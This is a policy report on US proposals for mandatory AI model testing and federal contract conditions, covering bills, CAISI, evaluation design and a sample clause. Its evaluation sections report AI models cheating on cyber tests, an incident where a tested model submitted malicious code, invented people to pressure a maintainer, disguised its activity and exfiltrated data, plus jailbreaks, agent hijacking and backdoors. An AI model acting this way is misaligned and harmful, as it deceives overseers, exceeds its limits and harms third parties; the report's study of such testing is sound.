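A developer can avoid a contract condition by giving up federal sales. To avoid the duty in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, it would have to keep its large models away from American customers, and even that might not be enough, because the duty to take part starts with training.

The duty would therefore apply to companies that a contract condition might miss. Meta would have to take part before publishing a large enough Llama model, even if no agency signed a contract for it. The duty would also cover a Chinese developer that offered a large model in the United States, though a fine would be hard to collect from a company with no American assets.

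The minimum fine adds up to $365 million a year. That is about 2.6% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in February 2026, and about half of the government sales it might lose by refusing a contract condition. A rich company could afford the minimum, but the fine could be higher. The company would also be breaking the law, which is harder to explain to investors and customers than turning down a contract.

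Under a contract condition, the pensions bureau could require a test of a small model that falls below the bill's computing threshold. It could also ask to see the results, whereas the bill provides for reports to developers and Congress but not to officials buying AI.

The duty would have much firmer legal authority under the bill because it would not rely on the Procurement Act. A new president could not revoke it by executive order, although an unenthusiastic energy secretary could run the programme badly.

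### Why the Energy Department?

The bill does not explain why Energy rather than Commerce would run the tests. An obvious reason is that Energy's national laboratories have nuclear weapons specialists, secure facilities and some of the world's fastest computers. New Mexico senator Ben Ray Luján's office made a similar argument for the TEST AI Act, a separate bill from him and four colleagues in both parties. But that bill would combine Energy's technical expertise and computing power with NIST's knowledge of AI risk, so expertise alone does not explain why Hawley and Blumenthal left NIST out of their bill.

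Politics may also have mattered. About four months earlier, Lutnick had renamed the AI Safety Institute and ruled out regulating AI models. That gave senators who wanted compulsory tests a reason to look for another department, though this is an inference from the timing.

Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) noted that the White House was warning that regulation could hold back American companies in competition with China. The blog Chemical Facility Security News objected in 2025 that the bill provided no new money, and that its compulsory disclosures and fines amounted to a de facto regulatory scheme that would certainly grow. It is hard to dispute that the bill would be regulatory from the start, since it would ban releasing a product without complying.

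Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) quotes a statement in which Hawley replied to such concerns in general terms, saying that national security, civil liberties and workers should not "take a back seat to AI". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which proposed the contract condition eight months later, supported the bill. In ARI's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, Brad Carson called the bill "a serious attempt" at transparency and accountability for the most advanced developers.

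### Writing CAISI into law

The House Science Committee preferred a much milder approach. On June 25, 2026, it voted unanimously for a bill to establish CAISI by statute, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would also rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation. This fourth name would bring back the initials CAISI.

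The bill would authorise more money for CAISI and let it hire a limited number of "critical technical experts". Roll Call mentions no power in the bill to demand a model, delay a release or fine a developer. CAISI would keep testing the models that developers agreed to share. The committee took the same voluntary approach in other bills that day, which would have NIST set up programmes for tracking flaws in AI systems and documenting models.

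*S. 3952*, a Senate bill from February 2026, has similar aims. It would also write the centre into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. Its sponsors come from both parties and include Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell.

These bills would make a contract condition easier to maintain, but they would not create one. A commerce secretary could close CAISI by memo and leave contractors with a clause that nobody could help them meet. A statute would remove most of that risk. But the pensions bureau would still need its own authority to require a test, and nothing reported about Obernolte's bill suggests it would require CAISI to test a newcomer such as Ellery on request.

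### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte also drafted a much larger bill, the 269-page Great American AI Act, with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They released the draft on June 4, 2026, two days after Trump signed his order on cyber-capable models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists the draft's four parts as frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. The draft would also have established CAISI in law.

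The part on frontier AI applied mainly to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper adds that outside audits would be mandatory.

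The sponsors released the draft for comment. On July 23, they introduced a revised version of its main frontier AI provisions as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations for a frontier model but divides developers into three tiers.

| Tier | Threshold over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report serious incidents, usually within 72 hours |
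| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish a risk plan, register with the Commerce Department and pay for a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed private verifier for continuing assessments |

Google and OpenAI would almost certainly be in the top tier. Ellery, with $60 million in training costs and $200 million in revenue, would be in the lowest tier, and only if one of its models crossed the computing threshold. A laboratory that had spent billions but had almost no revenue would also be in the lowest tier, because the higher tiers require both revenue and spending. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

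The yearly audit would check whether a large developer followed its own risk plan. The verifier would go further and judge whether the plan, and the developer's work under it, kept catastrophic risk acceptable. The bill considers the risk acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether they do, and a very useful model could qualify despite a substantial danger.

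The biggest developers would therefore have to undergo outside assessment, but CAISI would not do it. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, does not mention the centre. The bill also does not require an assessment before each release. Verifiers would have to report at least every six months, so a developer could release a new model between reports. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time.

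An unfavourable report would not block a release by itself. The developer would have to say how it planned to respond, and regulations could require it to fix some problems. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary could then issue an emergency order stopping or limiting the model's development, release or internal use. A first order could last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

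The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable one getting its licence. Even if the bill had become law in December 2026 and officials had used all 180 days, the deadline for hiring a verifier would have fallen no earlier than mid-2028.

### Could the FRONTIER Act limit a contract condition?

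The FRONTIER Act does not mention federal contracts. It protects states' power to set rules for the AI that their own governments buy, so California could still require tests of the models it buys.

Another provision could limit a federal testing condition. It would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The rule would cover any action with the "purpose or effect" of restricting or placing conditions on a model's release. A developer could ask a federal court in Washington to stop officials who tried to restrict a model another way.

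The pensions bureau could probably still require a CAISI test of the model it was buying, since that is a routine product check and not a response to an emergency. ARI's proposed greenlight would be easier to challenge. If officials refused one because a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer lost its federal contracts, the developer could argue that the refusal was effectively an emergency order.

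The government would answer that the developer was still free to release the model and that the danger was not imminent. But the bill defines imminent risk loosely, as "present or impending", so the developer could argue that the danger qualified. The same provision might have given Anthropic a way to challenge the export controls on Mythos and Fable in June, depending on the reasons officials gave for them.

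The act could also make one kind of contract condition easier to apply. OpenAI wants agencies to avoid models without a "recognized safety evaluation", and agencies could decide to recognise a licensed verifier's report. But the report covers a developer's whole approach to risk and may contain little about the version an agency wants to buy.

### Cantwell's framework

On October 7, 2026, Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a plan that would be stricter than either the Hawley-Blumenthal bill or the FRONTIER Act because it would set a pass-fail rule for the whole market. Her committee staff's release, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, calls for NIST to write enforceable safety standards and for developers not to release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets them.

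Government testers and private experts would share the work, and testing would continue after release. A committee aide told Roll Call that national security specialists might test whether a model can help design a nuclear or biological weapon (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Private testers might examine whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. Cantwell had earlier argued that federal agencies, including the national laboratories, must lead the testing (*Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*).

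The framework has six principles but no bill text, and the aide hoped to turn it into one or more bipartisan bills. It does not define a covered model precisely enough for a developer to know whether a model would qualify, and the aide said later talks would settle the penalties. Roll Call reports no link to federal contracts. The plan differs greatly from the voluntary standards in the bill Cantwell co-sponsored in February.

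### State laws and private verifiers

The most disputed part of Obernolte and Trahan's proposals is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The June draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It would have displaced frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

Carson called this a "generational mistake". In his view, states had protected the public from technology companies while Congress stalled, and the draft would stop them from responding to new harms. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little in return for overriding state laws. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that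 industry and labour groups also opposed it by mid-June.

Trahan's office replied that rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers work better at the federal level, and that state attorneys general could still enforce them. Obernolte and his Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin also wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

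The FRONTIER Act would partly address the critics' concerns by taking less authority from states. It would override only state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, leaving states free to protect children and regulate how people use AI. But it drops the three-year limit, so the override would be permanent unless Congress changed the law.

Cantwell has drawn the opposite complaint. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework will help consumers and companies only if it replaces state rules. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, also wants a federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state rules.

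Safety groups also disagree with the FRONTIER Act's sponsors about private verifiers. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) only partly welcomed the bill. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI says that the government should hand the work to private assessors only gradually, as a healthy market develops. Even then, ARI says, officials must approve the assessors and be able to act when assessors fail. The FRONTIER Act includes licences and emergency orders, but it relies on private verifiers from the start.

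In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Cantwell's framework, published three weeks later, comes close to meeting the first two requests.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

| Proposal | Is testing mandatory? | Who tests? | Federal contracts | Last reported step |
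|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Yes, above 10²⁶ calculations | Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | Not mentioned | Sent to Senate Commerce Committee, September 2025 |
| Obernolte's CAISI bill | No compulsory testing reported | CAISI | No condition reported | House Science Committee approval, June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Outside audits for large developers | Private auditors | No condition reported | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
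| FRONTIER Act | Audits for large developers; continuing assessments for very large ones | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Not mentioned | Sent to House committees, July 2026 |
| Cantwell framework | Yes, before release and afterwards | Government and private experts | No condition reported | Published as principles, October 2026 |

Supporters had hoped for faster progress after an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In mid-September, ten House members from both parties, including Obernolte and Trahan, urged their leaders to act at once, but the House left a day early for a recess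 that lasted through the midterm elections (FedScoop, 2026, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*). By then, House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but the House Science Committee's unanimous vote will not carry over. In October, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on his own AI bill without Cantwell.

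Democrats take over the majority in January (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). That may help supporters of mandatory testing, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. In September he called fears about AI a "hoax". If he rejected a testing law, he would be unlikely to order a government-wide contract clause instead, so individual agencies would be left to decide what tests to require of the models they buy.

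## What would the tests have to cover?

If the fictional Federal Pensions Bureau's contract required only that CAISI had tested the model, an hour of chemistry questions on last year's version might satisfy it. The bureau would have to specify which dangers CAISI should test for, which version of the model it gets and when, how much evaluators can see of the model's workings, and how they keep the model from doing harm during a test. The best published examples come from CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

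### Which dangers?

In 2024, CAISI and AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the test of Claude also covered safeguards. With bioinformatics software, Claude matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*. In most cases the evaluators got past its safeguards with jailbreaks that were already public. OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that o1 had trouble using tools, so its score may have understated its ability.

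Newer models far exceed those scores, but a clause written today would list much the same subjects. The way evaluators measure danger has changed. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that they should measure how much risk a model adds beyond the tools an attacker already has. For example, a model that recites a textbook adds little risk if the attacker already owns the book.

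One way to measure the added risk is to give people the same tasks with and without a model. In *LLM novice uplift on dual-use in silico biology tasks* (2026), novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so a trial with people can understate what a model can do. But the participants worked on computers, so the study did not test the laboratory skill that making a pathogen also requires.

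CAISI's newest public test, DualChem, covers chemistry. Scale AI released it on October 28, 2026, under its research agreement with CAISI. Scale told FedScoop that the government had chosen the subject. Chemistry experts wrote the 600 questions, which cover tasks such as designing and purifying molecules. Each question could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning harm.

Scale ran more than 30 models on the questions. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that the models got about 50% right on average and the best got about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% alone and 48% with a model's help, roughly the same as an average model by itself.

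In DualChem, the models often recognised that a question was dual-use and answered it anyway. Refusing would also have turned away a graduate student with the same question, so it is hard to say what share of refusals would be right. DualChem is useful for measuring how much help a model gives, but it would be a poor basis for a pass mark.

Testing safeguards properly takes many attempts. Raconteur reports that AISI's evaluations of 22 models involved 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards or carry out illicit tasks. Every model proved vulnerable, but the attempts produced only about 62,000 harmful behaviours, a rate of 3.4%. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an evaluator who tried ten times would find nothing about 70% of the time.

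The bureau should also ask for tests of loss of control, which is when a model acts outside the limits its operators set. In September 2026, AISI found that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Backdoors are the hardest danger to test for. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and an evaluator who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to find it. AISI, working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reported in October 2025 that attackers may be able to plant backdoors through training data more easily than researchers had believed. A clause can require CAISI to look for backdoors, but the bureau shouldn't take a clean result as proof that there are none.

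### How a cyber test runs

Evaluators often test hacking skill by building a cyber range, a simulated computer network. They give an AI agent a target, such as a protected file, and let it work without help. Because a model may succeed once and fail the next time, they repeat the run several times and record the success rate, time and cost.

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak path for models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in this one. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

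| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of model usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

At those prices, a dozen runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000. Building a range hard enough to tell strong models apart is the expensive part, and the range may not stay hard for long. Until April 2026, no model had beaten even AISI's small, weakly defended range. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unbeaten for much longer. The bureau's clause should therefore call for CAISI's current cyber tests rather than name a particular one, which could be obsolete before the contract ends.

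AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the evaluators had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so ordinary customers could not expect the same performance. Nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start.

Another tester, the private security company Irregular, reached a milder verdict on one of the same models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 100% success rate in network attack simulations but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Zero Energy was also hardened, presumably in a different way. An agency that knew only that GPT-6 Astra had been through "a cyber test" would not know which finding it was relying on, so it would need a description of the target along with the score.

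Some tests only rank models. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. The ranking helps officials follow the competition with China, but the bureau can't use it to determine whether Kimi K3, or any of the models ahead of it, is safe to put on a network.

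### Which version of the model?

CAISI could test the base model, a reduced-safeguard version or the finished product. A base model has had its initial training, but its developer has not yet taught it to follow instructions. It mostly continues whatever text it receives, so it is awkward to test and unlike anything the bureau would use. A reduced-safeguard version follows instructions, so it is better for measuring what a model can do.

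Tests of the finished product can give very different results from tests of a version with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is much better at hacking, but by that measure it lets through about a fifth as many harmful requests. If CAISI tested only reduced-safeguard versions, Astra would look like the more dangerous purchase, but testing only the finished products would not show what an attacker could do after getting past Astra's safeguards.

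Giving a model tools can also create weaknesses that neither version of the model has on its own. In 2025 CAISI's evaluators found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and acts for its user. They combined ordinary software flaws with a way of hijacking the model, which let them take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The bureau's caseworkers would use a complete product, so CAISI should get both the product and a reduced-safeguard version.

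### When should testing happen?

The bureau has the strongest case for requiring a test before its caseworkers use the model. Requiring a test before public release would protect more people but, like the broad clause, is harder to justify in a contract.

The two dates can be close together. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, 2026, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. Four days were enough because the range already existed. A trial with human participants would take much longer to organise; in the biology study, some participants spent up to 13 hours on a single task.

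A single test goes out of date when the developer changes the model. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier checkpoint. With so few attempts, that difference could be chance. But the newer checkpoint also solved a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done.

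Developers adjust their products constantly, and CAISI could not retest after every adjustment. The bureau could limit retesting to changes that plausibly affect risk: new weights, new tools or permissions, weaker safeguards, and large increases in the computing power available for each task. The last is included because AISI found in 2026 that raising this limit changes how capable a model appears. Northgate, the reseller, would need its supplier to tell it about such changes, since it might not notice them itself.

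A test before public release may come too late to address loss of control, because a developer's staff may have been using the model for months. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff use it.

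CAISI could in principle run a similar check for every developer, but that would fit better in a law than in a pensions contract. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, for example, would impose duties that begin with training.

### How much access?

More access lets evaluators find more, but it also exposes more of the developer's secrets.

| Access | What evaluators can do | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
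| Interface only | Send requests, connect tools, and score answers and actions | Why the model acted as it did |
| Interface and internal reasoning | Also read the text the model writes while working through a task | Causes that the written reasoning leaves out |
| Weights | Also retrain the model, examine its internal activity and run it on government computers | Backdoors with well-hidden triggers |

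A developer can give evaluators interface access to a version of the model with reduced safeguards by running that version on its own servers. This access would be enough to produce a score, but the score might be misleading. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. To tell a real break-in from a shortcut, evaluators need a record of what the model did, and the model's reasoning helps them interpret that record.

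A model's weights are the most valuable thing its developer has, and a stolen copy cannot be recalled. The bureau would struggle to explain why a contract to summarise claim files required the developer to hand over its weights. Models with published weights are an exception because CAISI can download them, though it still needs somewhere to run them. In early 2026, NIST looked for companies that could host newly released open-weight models for its evaluations.

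NIST also wanted hosts that would not retain the data from CAISI's tests, Hansen reported in MeriTalk. Retention is a greater concern with closed models, because secret questions sent through a developer's interface reach the developer's own servers. Scale kept DualChem's questions private because models can learn a widely distributed test. A developer that stored test questions could spoil the test for its next model, even by accident. The clause should therefore forbid developers to keep CAISI's questions or train on them.

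### When a test causes harm

In July 2026, models that AISI was testing acted against real people. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges and ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of Mythos 5's 43, or about one in five.

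In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone questioned the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

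On the morning of July 28, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25, and the staff caught it through general security monitoring, because nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran.

AISI had left the internet open, so the agents did not break out of a sealed environment. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in some runs where the task was solvable.

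Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the task in simulation for a follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other providers gave similar results, so choosing a different supplier would not remove the problem.

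AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (October 1, 2026) said the institute could resume most of its evaluations. AISI had tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests.

Developers give CAISI the same kind of reduced-safeguard models, so a contract that sends it more of them should come with containment rules. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly and shutdown procedures they have tried. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access each time, and checks that a model can complete a task by the intended route.

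A contract between the bureau and Northgate cannot bind CAISI, which is not a party to it. The bureau would need to put these rules in its own agreement with CAISI, and could then make Northgate's duty depend on them. It should also decide what happens if testing pauses. Otherwise, if CAISI had an accident and stopped testing for two months, Ellery could lose a contract because of someone else's mistake.

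### National security or pension files?

CAISI's tests focus on national security, while the bureau mainly needs to know whether a model summarises claims accurately and keeps claimants' details private. There is still a good case for having CAISI run the national security tests. AISI pointed out in 2024 that government evaluators have national security expertise and information that outsiders lack, and the bureau has no weapons specialists.

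Tests of fitness for use are different because the result depends on who will use the model. Two Energy Department tools for critical infrastructure operators illustrate how such tests can work. Stormbreaker lets users change one part of a system at a time, such as its instructions or tools, and measure the effect, or make a task harder until the model fails. The department says its Mjölnir testbed compares how well models resist manipulation and protect sensitive data, so that a utility can see which is more robust and by how much.

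The bureau could do something similar with a few hundred old claim files whose correct summaries it already knows. It wouldn't need a reduced-safeguard version or CAISI's help. An agency that wanted an agent to run the heating in its buildings would need different tests, and SecureWorld notes that CAISI's work mainly covers software and gives less attention to physical systems.

The two kinds of testing overlap on hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. For example, a claimant could send a letter with hidden text that tells the model to approve the claim. In January 2025 CAISI, under its original name, reported that new attacks had raised the rate of successful hijacking of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and reported that agents built on DeepSeek's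 most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on American frontier models.

Results like these would help both a pensions office and an intelligence agency. If CAISI had time for only a few tests of a model meant for civilian agencies, tests for hijacking should rank near the top, ahead of tests for knowledge of toxins. The pensions office should keep the job of checking summaries of pension claims.

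### A sample clause

The wording below is an illustration and comes from no existing proposal. It requires access and sets no pass mark.

> The contractor shall ensure that the developer gives CAISI 30 days' access to the complete product and to a version with reduced safeguards before the bureau uses the model. CAISI may test for hijacking, weak safeguards, backdoors, actions outside the operator's limits, and help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. CAISI may read the model's internal reasoning but may not demand unpublished weights. The developer shall not keep CAISI's questions or train on them. The contractor shall arrange a new test before the bureau uses a version with new weights, new tools, wider permissions, weaker safeguards or much more computing power per task. These duties apply only if CAISI blocks all outside connections it has not specifically approved,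 monitors each run live and can shut it down at once. If CAISI suspends testing, the contractor's deadlines extend by the length of the suspension. The bureau shall test the product's accuracy and privacy on its own files.

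## Should the condition require access to the model or a passing result?

Northgate, the reseller in the hypothetical pensions purchase, could satisfy the bureau's sample clause with a model that did badly on every test. Requiring a pass mark would be stricter, but evaluators have no agreed standard for several of the dangers, and passing every test is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### Between access and a pass mark

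An agency can ask for more than access without setting a pass mark.

| Condition | What the developer must do | If the model does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Access only | Let CAISI test the model | The agency can buy it, perhaps without knowing |
| Access with findings | Also give CAISI's findings to the agency or the public | The agency can buy it, knowing the result |
| Required fixes | Also fix the serious problems CAISI found | The agency can buy it after the fixes |
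| Pass-fail | Meet a set standard | The agency cannot buy it |

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a pass-fail condition, under which a developer would need a "greenlight for release" to win contracts. OpenAI's purchasing limit would require little more than giving CAISI access to the model. Its separate proposal on public release would also require developers to publish what CAISI found and how they responded.

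The label in Trump's June order, which Tillipman calls "a classified risk label", does not fit anywhere in the table. An agency can't treat the label as a fail, because it doesn't reflect how good a model's safeguards are. It also can't treat the lack of a label as a pass, because the label covers only cyber capabilities.

If the condition requires only access, the bureau might buy a dangerous model without knowing it. CAISI reports its findings to the developer, and NIST has not said which other officials see them. One department could know that a model is easy to hijack while another signs a contract for it. The bureau could prevent this by requiring the developer to hand over CAISI's findings before the award.

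### What Anthropic would do about a failure

Anthropic's June 2026 framework gives the most detailed account from any leading developer of what should follow a bad result. Anthropic wants there to eventually be a way "to block or deter" dangerous models, but it presents the blocking powers as options and suggests that policymakers could start with something lighter. This is more tentative than Khan's description of the framework, which compares it to aviation regulation, with a government that can block or reverse deployments that fail.

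The framework would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Ellery, the newcomer in the pensions purchase, is too small to be covered. A covered developer would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would also hire an independent evaluator to check its conclusions.

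A government agency could then act on any of four violations. Three concern the process: the developer did not complete or publish the required reports, the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or the evaluator had too little time or access. The fourth concerns the result, and occurs when the developer's own assessment or the independent one finds that the models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with their safeguards working. A high score on a hacking test would not by itself be a violation.

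For any of these violations, the agency could seek a fine or a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrects the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models that customers already use. Under one option, the agency would have to go to court for each remedy, with temporary measures available if a catastrophe seemed imminent. Another option would stop the agency from acting on its own view of the risk.

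That last limit protects developers from a hostile official, but it gives a lot of power to an evaluator the developer chooses. Anthropic acknowledges that companies might look for a lenient one, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases.

An agency writing a pass-fail contract condition could use the framework's definition of a bad result, which applies to the product with its safeguards in place.

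### An entry requirement or a scoring advantage

Tillipman distinguishes two ways of using testing in a purchase. It can be a "floor", which every bidder must meet to be eligible, or a "discriminator", which is optional but gives a bidder a better rating.

Suppose the bureau gives up to 40 points for price, 50 for quality and 10 for completing CAISI's tests. Both models earn 45 points for quality. Ellery's price is a fifth lower, so it gets all 40 points for price and Northgate gets 32. Only Northgate's model has completed the tests, so Northgate wins 87 to 85. If testing were worth five points, Ellery would win 85 to 82. Agencies often use ratings such as "good" and "outstanding" instead of points, which would make the effect of testing harder for Ellery to see.

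Tillipman warns that a factor that agencies use to choose between bidders can later become a minimum requirement. Once most serious bidders have taken the tests, an agency loses little by requiring them.

An agency can also combine the two. The bureau could require every bidder to give CAISI access, then award more points to models that attackers find harder to hijack. It would not need to set a cutoff that accepts a model hijacked 1% of the time but rejects one hijacked 1.1% of the time. The comparison would be fair only if the models behaved the same way in the test as in actual use, which is doubtful for the newest ones.

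### The case for asking only for access

CAISI can start testing before anyone agrees on a standard. Khan points out that evaluators have no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI that speeds up its own development. If agencies couldn't sign contracts until there was a pass mark for those dangers, they might wait for years. Meanwhile, testers with access can learn which measurements predict problems.

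Developers would also have less reason to limit what they share with CAISI if the condition required only access. They currently give CAISI copies of models with reduced safeguards, which makes the models look as dangerous as possible. A company that could lose federal sales over the results would probably argue about every copy it had to provide.

The obvious objection to requiring only access is that the government might buy a model it knows to be dangerous. Khan makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's release proposal, under which CAISI could not stop a launch. She thinks that publishing a warning and holding the developer liable afterwards may be enough for most harms, but that neither would undo a catastrophe. If a model processes pension files, the likely harms are false approvals and leaked records, and an official who had read a bad test report would have to explain the purchase if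 something went wrong. It would be reckless to rely on officials' fear of embarrassment when buying an agent that controls a power grid.

If the condition requires only access, officials can also end up applying an unwritten passing standard. Officials imposed the June export controls over a jailbreak of Fable 5 days after the model's release, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had found only "minor" security flaws, which other public models could also find, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*. The company said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair process set out in law.

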